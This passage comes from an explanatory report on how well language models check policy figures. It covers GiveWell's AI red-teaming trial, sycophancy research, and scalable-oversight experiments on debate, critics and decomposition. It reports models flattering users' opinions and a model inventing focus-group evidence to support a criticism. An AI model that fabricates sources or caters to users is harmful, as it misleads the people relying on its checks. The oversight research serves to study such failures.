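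Jhang found a milder version in newer models. When asked to set aside a known outcome and judge how likely it had been, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities than when they didn't know the outcome. They may have overcorrected, though Jhang doesn't identify a cause.

Withholding the information worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer from a copy of itself that had not seen the biasing details, which in the sycophancy tests included the user's opinion. The models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and sycophancy fell sharply, although they sometimes overrode the copy in the user's favour. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of the cases where it had been told to ignore race and gender, so the analyst should withhold biasing details rather than leave that choice to the model.

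To check a single figure, the analyst has to ask the model for an estimate in a new conversation, before it sees the claim. The analyst also has to remove anything that reveals the figure. For example, if a report gives the cost of free lunches for a million pupils as £6 billion and then gives the cost per pupil as £6,000, both figures have to be removed, because the model can calculate the total from the cost per pupil.

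It is also better to save the model's first estimate and compare it with the claim in a spreadsheet, outside the conversation, because models can be overconfident in their own work. When Petrov and colleagues presented the false theorems to models as if the models had written them, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, but the weaker models' failure rates rose by up to 16 percentage points. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) found that a model was less overconfident about its answer when the answer was presented as the user's.

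A blind estimate can't be influenced by the claimed number or the user's opinion, but the model may still not know the answer. Asking for several estimates at once doesn't reliably reduce anchoring. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates, the anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

Structural errors need a different approach, because the model has to read the argument to find them. The analyst can still remove the author's name, phrases such as "we are confident" and any hint of what the user hopes to hear. The prompt shouldn't state how many errors to expect, and it should say that there may be none.

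Specific instructions seem to help more than general ones. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models "Do not be sycophantic" on the debate questions, Llama became more sycophantic, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted towards contradicting the user. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate fell by 34 points, to about 36%. For Qwen3-4B, a similar warning combined with repeated rounds of self-checking lowered the rate from 56% to 32%, while extra training lowered it only to 51%. A full test would also count the true theorems that a warned model rejects.

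The best results in SWAY came from making the model consider the opposite opinion. Ten worked examples taught it to go through five steps:

1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
2. Work out the answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Give the answer while ignoring the user's assumption.
5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

The method brought most scores on the debate questions close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6's score with a user who was certain fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict the user, did so even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answer when the prompt contained real evidence, so the method hadn't simply stopped it from changing its answers.

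An analyst could check a policy argument the same way by giving it to the model in two separate conversations, noting in one that the user thinks the total is right and in the other that the user thinks it is wrong. If the model accepts a rail line's £180 million of benefits in the first conversation and reports double counting in the second, its verdict is not evidence either way. The benefits may still overlap, so the analyst should check for double counting directly.

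## How useful are language models to organisations that check policy analysis?

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) is one of the most detailed published accounts of an organisation using language models to criticise its own analysis. GiveWell is an American charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to health programmes in poorer countries. It compares programmes using spreadsheets that estimate how much good each does per dollar. Staff sometimes "red team" this work, which means looking for ways it could be wrong, but they don't have time to do so for every grant. The report describes the results of tests they ran between May and September 2025 to see whether AI could help.

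At first, staff simply gave a model a published report and asked for criticisms. Many of the answers repeated concerns that the report already discussed, raised academic points that wouldn't affect the results, or exaggerated speculative problems. After some trial and error, the team settled on two steps:

1. ChatGPT 5 Pro's Deep Research feature wrote a 15- to 20-page overview of the academic literature on the programme.
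2. A model received this overview along with GiveWell's published report and some internal documents. The prompt told it to draft 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the report already covered each one, assess how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and choose the best 15.

GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro for the second step and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. Researchers who knew each programme then picked the criticisms worth investigating. The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per programme, including an hour reading the output.

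| Programme | Criticisms | Worth investigating | New to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnourished children | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria chemoprevention (preventive drugs for children) | At least 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

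GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the criticisms were useful. Excluding chemoprevention, for which the total is uncertain, staff kept 14 of about 85 criticisms, and only six of those were new to them. Staff had already thought of the other eight but had not included them in the documents they gave the model. In a forum discussion of the trial, GiveWell added that these points weren't in its public writing on the topics either, so the model is unlikely to have learned them from GiveWell in training.

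Staff spent 75 minutes on each programme, which works out at about 27 minutes for each criticism worth investigating and about an hour for each new one, excluding the time spent developing the prompts and following up the criticisms. Most of the output was useless, but a researcher could read and judge each criticism in about four minutes. As with the Refine report that Toda received, the readers knew the work well enough to reject bad objections quickly.

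By December 2025, staff thought newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%, mainly because they made up less and their output better matched what GiveWell was looking for. This is an informal impression, because nobody had repeated the trial.

### What did the model get right and wrong?

One of the new criticisms concerned GiveWell's estimate of the benefit of treating malnourished children, which was based partly on the children's measurements at admission and discharge. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, the time of day and measurement error. Because programmes admit children when they measure low, they will admit some whose measured weight is unusually low that day. Those children would tend to weigh more the next time even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean.

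Suppose a programme admits children who weigh less than 8 kg. A child who usually weighs 8.1 kg arrives on a day when the scales show 7.9 kg, and leaves weighing 8.6 kg:

8.6 − 7.9 = 0.7 kg

The subtraction is correct, but 0.2 kg of the gain is a return to the child's usual weight. This is a structural error, because the effect of treatment is the difference between the child's final weight and what it would have been without treatment. GiveWell agreed that the problem probably inflates its estimate, though the estimate also leaves out some benefits, such as antibiotics and medical referrals. GiveWell has started looking for other ways to model the programme.

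Another new criticism was that GiveWell had not explicitly modelled false positives in syphilis tests. If 20 of 1,000 pregnant women have syphilis and the test wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it produces 49 false positives and at most 20 true ones. Programmes in areas with little syphilis could spend much of their treatment budget on women who don't have it.

Some criticisms were reasonable but came with invented evidence. The model argued that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. When staff asked about the focus groups, it couldn't substantiate them, and GiveWell's own quick search found no trace of them. Staff still thought the concern was plausible and planned to ask officials about it. Judging the concern separately from its cited source let them keep a reasonable point without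 repeating a fabrication.

The model also put numbers on its criticisms without a sound basis, claiming for example that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%". To support a figure like that, it would have had to change an input in GiveWell's spreadsheet and recalculate the result. GiveWell suspects that the models couldn't work properly with spreadsheets that have many sheets. The models also criticised data sources that GiveWell doesn't use.

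Asking the AI for many citations at the start made its criticisms worse, so staff asked for sources afterwards, and only for the points they found credible. Asking the AI to filter its own output didn't help either.

The trial suggests that the models were best at finding published research that GiveWell hadn't yet read. They pointed to unfamiliar studies on syphilis, but added little on bed nets, which GiveWell had already researched thoroughly. Finding new studies is useful to an organisation entering a new field, but it is a different task from finding a mistake in an argument.

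### How many problems did the models miss?

The 15% figure is a stricter measure than precision, because correct criticisms did not count as useful if they were too minor to matter or GiveWell had already dealt with them. The trial could not measure recall, because nobody had a list of the real problems in the six analyses.

The chemoprevention case comes closest to providing one. While the models were criticising that programme, a separate team of GiveWell staff spent several weeks reviewing its monitoring, implementation and costs. The AI independently raised some of the same concerns about monitoring. One of the criticisms that staff kept was about coverage, which GiveWell estimates largely from administrative data:

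coverage = children treated ÷ children eligible

If a programme treats 90,000 children and officials believe 100,000 are eligible, coverage looks like 90%. If 120,000 are eligible, actual coverage is 75%. The division is right in both cases, so the only way to catch the error is to find another estimate of the eligible population. GiveWell is considering using satellite data for that estimate.

The AI also criticised GiveWell for relying on caregivers' memories to estimate how many children take their second and third daily doses at home, and suggested checking with blood samples. By August 2026 GiveWell was funding such tests in Burkina Faso, but its staff already knew about the problem, so the AI's suggestion may not have led to the tests.

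Even here, recall is impossible to calculate, because GiveWell doesn't say how many of the human team's concerns the AI missed. When scoring the AI's criticisms, staff also set aside some that the human team had already raised, but in a test of recall those matches would count as successes.

An earlier human review shows how much the missed problems could matter. In 2023 GiveWell staff red teamed its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, fixing these led it to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and not to make about $20 million that it would have. It granted about $340 million to these programmes that year. By contrast, GiveWell didn't expect the AI criticisms to cause major changes in its grants.

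Most of the money moved because staff compared estimates of disease and death from several sources. For example, they found that their usual source greatly underestimated the burden of malaria in Chad, and they directed over $29 million in new funding there. A model that reads only GiveWell's own report would probably miss this kind of error in a source.

The 2023 review also found that GiveWell had paid too little attention to overlap between programmes, which can lead to double counting. GiveWell later worked through a case in Burkina Faso, where children eligible for malaria vaccines account for about 60% of deaths among under-fives. It expected the vaccines to reach about 60% of those children and cut their mortality by 40%:

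0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%

The vaccines would therefore prevent about 14% of potential malaria deaths before a bed net campaign began. Counting those deaths among the ones that nets could prevent would overstate how effective the nets are.

The comparison with the AI trial isn't entirely fair. The human review took far more work and came first, so staff had already dealt with some of the largest problems before the models saw the analyses of bed nets and chemoprevention. A fairer test would give a model the versions from before 2023 and count how many of the 14 issues it found. But GiveWell has published those issues, so a current model may have learned them in training. An organisation with unpublished reviews could run the same test without this problem.

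The Unjournal's comparison of model and expert criticisms, described earlier, does measure the share of concerns that models missed, which varied widely between papers. But even expert criticism often has little effect on a paper. Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked 57 of The Unjournal's human evaluations and found clear evidence of substantive revisions to at least five papers, while another seven authors said they intended to revise. The researchers may have missed other revisions.

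### Was the prompt to blame?

*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a 2026 forum post by a developer named Todd, argued that GiveWell had asked one model to do too much in a single pass. Todd built an alternative that divides the work into six stages:

1. One AI agent splits the analysis into separate topics.
2. Other agents investigate one topic each. Their instructions state which data GiveWell uses, which adjustments it has already made and what not to re-examine.
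3. A verifier checks every citation and factual claim.
4. Another agent changes figures in GiveWell's actual spreadsheet to measure how much each criticism matters.
5. A pair of agents argue over whether the criticism holds up.
6. The last agent writes up the results.

These stages address the failures that GiveWell reported. The instructions in stage 2 should prevent complaints about data that GiveWell doesn't use, and stage 3 should catch invented focus groups. Stage 4 replaces a guess of "15-25%" with a calculation. But the instructions could hide errors. If they tell an agent that GiveWell has already adjusted for something, the agent may never check whether the adjustment was right.

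Todd first ran the system on water chlorination, for about $30. It produced 31 criticisms, of which 30 passed the verifier and 28 also passed the argument stage. Todd reports this as a success rate of about 90%, against 15% to 30% for GiveWell, and says that none of the citations were invented. Todd considered four of the findings critical, including that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine and that chlorine use declines over time.

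The two percentages measure different things. GiveWell's figure is the share of criticisms that its own researchers thought worth investigating, while Todd's is the share that other agents in the same system accepted. Todd acknowledges that the filters may be too lenient. Todd's system also started with the criticisms from GiveWell's trial, which already included the *Cryptosporidium* problem.

Commenters raised two more doubts. One asked whether GiveWell's analysis could have leaked into the new results. Todd replied that the system had found things GiveWell had missed and that the verifier used other sources. Another pointed out that Todd had used Claude while GiveWell's preferred results came from ChatGPT, so the difference could be due to the model. Todd answered that any decent model would have done as well, but he didn't report running the system with a different one.

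No independent expert seems to have scored Todd's criticisms. Someone could do this fairly easily by mixing them with GiveWell's original criticisms, removing anything that shows where each came from, and asking GiveWell's water researchers to judge them all by the same standard.

Brendan Phillips of GiveWell replied that it had since built its own system of several agents, most of which act as different kinds of reviewer. He said it performed better than the original but gave no figures. In an August 2026 podcast, GiveWell still described its success with AI criticism as limited.

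The same podcast included a more positive account of an AI model that GiveWell has trained to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets. The model works under human oversight and has freed staff from some tedious checking. This may work better than red teaming because a spreadsheet contains its formulas and many of its errors have a clear correction, whereas a red team has to think of what the analysis left out. GiveWell hasn't said what share of the errors the model finds or how often it raises false alarms.

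### What can a set of separate checks do?

RoastMyPost, a free tool for checking blog posts and research documents, gives different kinds of error to different programs. The research group QURI released it in December 2025. It works best on documents of up to about 10,000 words, and almost all of its language-model work used Claude Sonnet 4.5 at launch. Gooen (2025), in *Announcing RoastMyPost*, describes how the main checks work:

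| Check | Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Searches the web, then a model judges the claim | Whether a narrow factual claim matches published sources | Often lacks context, and checks only a limited number of claims |
| Arithmetic | A calculator program, with a language model as backup | Whether a simple sum is right | Mostly limited to simple expressions |
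| Fallacies | A language model looks for common errors of reasoning | That a passage may need a second look | Too critical, and doesn't search the web |
| Links | Requests the web page | That the website exists | Doesn't check whether the page supports the claim |

Separating the checks makes each result easier to interpret. When the calculator shows a multiplication error, for example, the reader can be fairly sure the error is real, whereas a reasoning flaw flagged by only one model may not be.

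But the design offers little protection against structural errors. In the earlier comparison of two training schemes, the arithmetic check could confirm that 600 ÷ 400 is 1.5, and the fact check might confirm both numbers. Only the fallacy check is likely to flag that the schemes had different numbers of trainees, and users complained about that check most.

Many of the complaints were about missing context. RoastMyPost splits a document into pieces and checks each piece separately. One user, Aidan Kankyoku, reported that it flagged a sentence in his introduction as an unsupported generalisation, although most of the post went on to support it. It also criticised a claim he had described only to argue against it. He clicked through many of the flags and found almost none that called for a change. Another user, Anthony DiGiovanni, found that two of the tool's general review prompts flagged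 "hidden assumptions" that he had discussed openly in his drafts.

A policy report would be vulnerable to the same problem, because its summary states conclusions that later chapters justify. Splitting the text can also hide double counting, because the overlapping benefits may end up in different pieces.

The fact check Kankyoku received also contained the claim that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp. Gooen suspected that this confused the number of animals killed (a flow) with the number alive at one time (a stock). The two can give opposite rankings. A farm that has 1,000 animals at a time and keeps each for a month kills 12,000 a year, while one that has 2,000 at a time and keeps each for a year kills 2,000. A fact checker therefore has to establish which quantity a claim refers to before looking for a source.

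Programs that look for fallacies often flag valid arguments by mistake. Singh (2026) trained a small language model on 703 extra pairs of arguments, each with a valid version and a nearly identical flawed one. On 300 examples from Reddit, the share of valid arguments that it wrongly flagged fell from 64% to about 27%, a large improvement that still leaves many false alarms.

Gooen recommends using RoastMyPost to suggest problems to a person who knows its limits, but says it isn't reliable enough to decide what an organisation publishes. Some users found it helpful, including David Reinstein of The Unjournal, who used it on posts and research evaluations. Nobody seems to have published RoastMyPost's recall or precision on a fixed set of documents.

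### Evidence from governments and other funders

Finance ministries, budget offices and audit bodies seem to have published almost nothing on how accurately language models check their figures. The closest government evidence is about using them to produce analysis. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial of 1,000 licences for Microsoft's AI assistant from October to December 2024. Staff who kept diaries for a week recorded about 1,400 uses, only 48 of them for data analysis.

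Most respondents (72%) were satisfied with Copilot, but users said it sometimes made things up, and the department found that they checked its output inconsistently. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reported that data analysis in Excel was slower or of lower quality with Copilot. This is weak evidence of how a current model would perform, because the department observed only six people working with Copilot and five without it, and the tools have changed a lot since 2024.

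Coefficient Giving, an American funder, uses AI to draft rough calculations of what a grant might achieve. In *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, Webster (2026) describes a web app that turns a grant idea into a first estimate. He says the results aren't perfect and that a grant investigator has to review them, but he doesn't report how often they are wrong.

Official guidance also leaves the final judgement to people. The FRC, the UK's accounting and audit regulator, lists human review among the safeguards for generative AI tools in its guidance for audit firms. For government analysis, the *AQuA Book* sets out four roles: a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off. A model could suggest problems to the analyst or the assurer, but they and the approver would remain responsible for the figures even if the model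 flagged nothing.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for UK government analysts, recommends keeping quality-assurance logs so that an office can explain its analysis and identify risks. An office could also use these logs to measure how well its AI checker works, by recording every flag, whether it was right, and any errors that people found later. Suppose the model raises 400 flags in a year, 100 of which are real errors, and people later find 25 errors that it missed. Its precision is 25%, and its recall is at most 100 ÷ 125 = 80%, because some errors may still be undiscovered.

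## Do people oversee quantitative claims better with a model's help?

A language model can write a forty-page estimate of a new policy's cost within minutes. An analyst could take days to check every figure, and may not have the training to assess some of the methods. Scalable oversight refers to techniques that let people supervise AI work they couldn't fully check unaided. Most of these techniques use other AI models to help with the checking.

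A model that finds many errors on its own doesn't always help people find them. People may dismiss its correct flags, or read less carefully because a model has already checked the document. The useful test is therefore to compare how well people judge quantitative claims with and without the model's help.

### Three ways to check one claim

Suppose a model writes this for a council:

> Insulating 50,000 council homes will cost £400 million. It will cut tenants' heating bills by £20 million a year and spending on gas by £10 million a year. The programme will therefore pay for itself in about 13 years.

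The division is right, since £400 million ÷ £30 million is 13.3. But tenants pay for gas through their heating bills. If the £10 million is part of the £20 million, the programme will take 20 years to pay for itself.

A critic is a model that lists possible faults. It might report that the two savings overlap, but also that the costing leaves out inflation and has no source for the number of homes. The analyst then has to work out which of these objections matter.

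In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. One might argue that the £10 million is for gas that the council burns in shared boilers and that tenants don't pay for. The other might point to a table in the appendix showing that tenants' bills already include that gas. The judge then needs to read one table instead of forty pages. The method depends on false claims being easier to refute than to defend.

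Decomposition splits the claim into parts that someone can look up or compute. They can find the number of homes in the council's records, get the cost from builders' quotes, and check the division with a calculator. Even if all of these are right, the payback time in this example would still be wrong. Decomposition catches the error only if one of the parts is whether the bills already include the gas.

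Experiments often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. Consultancy is closer to how most people use a chatbot, although a chatbot picks its own answer and may lean towards what the user seems to believe.

### What happened when researchers used ChatGPT?

The experiment closest to policy work had people check real studies. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (*PNAS*, 2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the study, its data or its code themselves.

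Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the results of one published study from economics, political science or psychology, look for errors in its code and data, and suggest two further checks on the findings.

| Average result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
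| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams reproduced a result by running the original authors' code and getting the published numbers. A team could do that and still miss every mistake, so the error counts are more relevant to oversight. An error was major if it could affect the claim being tested, for example by changing how the study measured its outcome. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it.

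The experiment doesn't show why. The assisted teams may have read the code less closely, or felt less responsible for the result. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found far more major errors than any other group, so the overall gap may not apply to everyone. Teams also varied a lot.

Assisted teams took slightly longer on average to reproduce the results, though the difference could be due to chance. In focus groups held later, assisted participants still said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

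The organisers chose studies with coding errors they already knew about, and the average team across all three groups missed about 85% of these errors. Human-only and assisted teams did not clearly differ on this measure, which weakens the case that ChatGPT made people worse at finding errors. Assisted teams also didn't report clearly more errors that weren't real. The safest reading is that ChatGPT did not measurably help teams find errors and may have done harm.

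These results are also old, since the teams worked with GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reports that an early reasoning model, o1-preview, was available at some of the later events but couldn't process files.

Newer models need much less help with this kind of work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best. The 37% figure for AI-led teams measured something slightly different, but it is clearly out of date as an estimate of what AI can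 reproduce.

It is less clear whether people with current models would find more errors than people alone, because nobody seems to have repeated the team experiment. Rewriting the code could help by exposing a mismatch between what a paper describes and what its code does. Rerunning the original code would only repeat the mismatch.

### Can a person improve on the model's answer?

A person who accepts everything a model writes will be exactly as accurate as the model. Oversight improves on this only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil:

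accuracy with oversight = m + (1 − m) × c − m × s

Suppose a person reviews a model's answers, correcting a share c of the wrong ones and replacing a share s of the right ones with wrong ones. If the model alone is right 75% of the time, the review improves accuracy only if c is more than three times as large as s. If the model is right 95% of the time, c has to be more than 19 times as large. Overseers therefore have to become more selective about which answers they change as models improve, or they will make the results worse.

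*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people answer more accurately after questioning a model, using 192 people and older GPT models. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, then questioned a model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model had scored 75% on its own.

People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the correction wasn't entirely the person's doing. The overall score implies that people also ended up with a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases (18%) where the model was right. They therefore corrected wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they abandoned right ones. Because the model was right three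 times as often as it was wrong, they needed three times the rate to match its accuracy.

Half of the participants first read a model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. Overall, they scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both sides may have made people less likely to defer to the model without making them much better at judging when they should.

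A full debate helped people more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, so random guessing would score 50%.

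| Judge | Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One model arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The debates probably helped people, though perhaps by less than the debate group's gain of 16.3 points. That group started below 50%, possibly through bad luck, so part of its improvement may be a return towards the level expected from guessing. Its final score was 9 points above the consultancy group's, but with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, that difference could also be luck. The evidence for a real benefit is stronger because people in another part of the study also improved after reading debates, from 52% to 63%.

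Combining several people's judgements helped further. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' votes, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. An office could easily copy this voting method by having several analysts read the same exchange separately and vote before they talk.

The results for weaker models are a reason not to leave people out. Debate improved GPT-5.2's judgements but made Gemma 3 4B's no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, though the drop could be due to chance. If an office had one model write a costing, two others debate it and a cheap model judge the debate, the result could be less accurate than if the cheap model had answered without the debate.

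### When is a critic worth having?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers could test every solution automatically, so they knew which judgements were correct.

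The experiment used five pairs of models. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

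In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many right solutions as before. An office that treats approved figures as safe to publish needs this kind of improvement.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The other pairs did not meet these two conditions. With only five pairs, this rule is plausible but not established. It also makes sense for people, since an analyst who forwards a critic's list to the author without testing any of it adds no judgement of their own.

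An office could apply the rule before it adopts a critic by giving the same twenty costings, some with known errors, to the critic and to an analyst working alone. If the critic is no better than the analyst at telling sound costings from faulty ones, its advice is unlikely to help. The office should then watch what analysts do with the critic's objections. Checking the objection to the insulation claim, for example, means opening the table of tenants' bills to see whether it includes gas.

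Elasky and colleagues also found that one written critique worked about as well as a critique followed by rebuttals. A single critique takes less work and is easier to fit into ordinary review. However, a claim about the benefits of a railway usually can't be tested the way a solution to a programming puzzle can, and none of these experiments on critics and debate used economic claims.

### When does help raise only confidence?

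A model's help can make people more confident in an answer without making them more accurate. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. Some also received step-by-step research guidance from GPT-4, but it gave them no overall advantage.

Consulting a single model can make people more confident in a wrong judgment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy session with one model, and those who read debates were more accurate. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate. An analyst who discusses a wrong total with one chatbot may likewise become more convinced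 of it.

People's confidence was more informative after a debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61% of judgements were right overall, compared with 74% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the judgements. Since even very confident people were wrong about a quarter of the time, an office could recheck claims when its reviewers were unsure, but their high confidence wouldn't be enough to justify approval.

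Professional reviewers also seem to value AI advice more than they act on it. In 2025 the AAAI conference, a large AI meeting, gave an AI review to each of 22,977 submitted papers, alongside the usual human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report what reviewers and chairs thought of them:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
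| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

The first two rows suggest that people and models find different problems, which is a good reason to use both. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and nobody checked whether the concerns were correct.

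The result in the last row has several possible explanations. The AI's concerns may have been too minor to change a verdict, or they may have confirmed what reviewers already thought. Reviewers may also have ignored good objections. A field trial can't show which explanation is right unless we know which papers had serious errors.

### Which parts of an argument can a machine rerun?

Debate leaves a person to choose between two competing accounts. Decomposition, which breaks the argument into parts, gives firmer evidence when someone can look up or calculate the answer to one of those parts.

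Splitting the reasoning into visible steps can by itself help people find errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 people AI explanations of school maths problems, most with a planted error, and asked them to find the faulty step. People who read ordinary text succeeded 73.5% of the time, while those who saw a diagram linking each quantity to the next succeeded 85.6% of the time and were about seven seconds faster per problem. Nine in ten explanations in the pool contained an error, far more than in ordinary work, so the test is weak evidence about how often people would mistake correct reasoning for faulty reasoning.

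A program can do all the arithmetic. *FormaFin* (2026) used a small language model to turn financial questions, such as how much more a company could borrow, into formulas. A program then calculated the answers and flagged any answer from another model that differed from its own. This caught 95.6% of a leading commercial model's errors and at least 98% of open-weight models' errors, but it also flagged about 5% of correct answers.

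At least 99% of the answers that passed the check were correct, even when they came from a model that got only 24% of the questions right. The program does its own calculation, so a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. But it uses the formula it is given. If the formula for the insulation programme adds £20 million and £10 million, the program will confirm that payback takes 13 years, even if those amounts shouldn't be added.

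*FinVerify* (2026) attributed 32 of 190 failed attempts at financial tasks by AI agents (17%) to a wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation. Recalculating from the same formula wouldn't expose such an error. One safeguard is to have two models write the formula separately. In *FormaFin*, the two versions agreed for 92% of the contract clauses, and on those, false flags fell to 0.8% or less. Two models could still make the same mistake.

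Rerunning a whole study goes further than checking a formula. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes a Stanford project that audited 50 papers on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option under constraints, such as the cheapest bus timetable. AI agents rebuilt the experiments from each paper's description, separately ran the authors' released code, and compared the results.

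The audits produced 1,105 possible errors, including these:

- A paper claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times, but the released timings showed 1.32 times.
- A routine that was supposed to find the exact minimum returned 3, while a search of every option found 2.
- A program divided by the wrong number of samples, which made every confidence interval 41% too wide.
- Researchers tested a method for filling in missing data only on the data they had used to fit it.

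The 41% may come from a program that used half the real number of samples. The width of a confidence interval usually varies with 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of samples, so halving n would make the interval √2, or about 1.41, times as wide. A reader of the finished paper would see only a slightly cautious result.

Policy analysis has equivalents of most of these. For example, a finance ministry could test a tax forecast only on the years used to build it, and report an accuracy that the forecast won't achieve next year. An agent with the data and the code can detect this, but one that reads only the published report may see no sign of it.

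Nobody has yet established how many of the Stanford audits' 1,105 findings are real, so the audits have no precision figure. They have no measure of recall either. Udell plans to have authors and experts judge the findings. The talk also cites a sample in which experts confirmed 263 of 316 findings, but those came from a different checker, by Bianchi and colleagues, which read papers without rerunning anything.

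Each audit takes about 40 minutes and produces an average of 22 findings, so most of the work would be in judging them. If an expert needs 20 minutes for each finding, that takes more than seven hours per paper. Some findings will be much quicker to judge, because anyone can confirm that 2 is less than 3 if the audit gives the example that produced those numbers. Scalable oversight works best when the model supplies this kind of checkable evidence rather than an opinion.

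### What can't be rerun?

A machine can do something useful for every part of the insulation claim, but it can't settle every part:

| Part of the claim | What a machine can do | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| There are 50,000 homes | Look up the number in the council's records | Whether the records cover the right homes |
| £400 million ÷ £30 million is about 13 | Recalculate it | Nothing |
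| Heating bills will fall by £20 million a year | Rerun the energy model with different assumptions | Which assumptions are realistic |
| The two savings are separate | Trace both figures to their sources | Whether they overlap, if the sources are unclear |
| Only money saved counts as a benefit | Show the result with other benefits included | Whether to include them |

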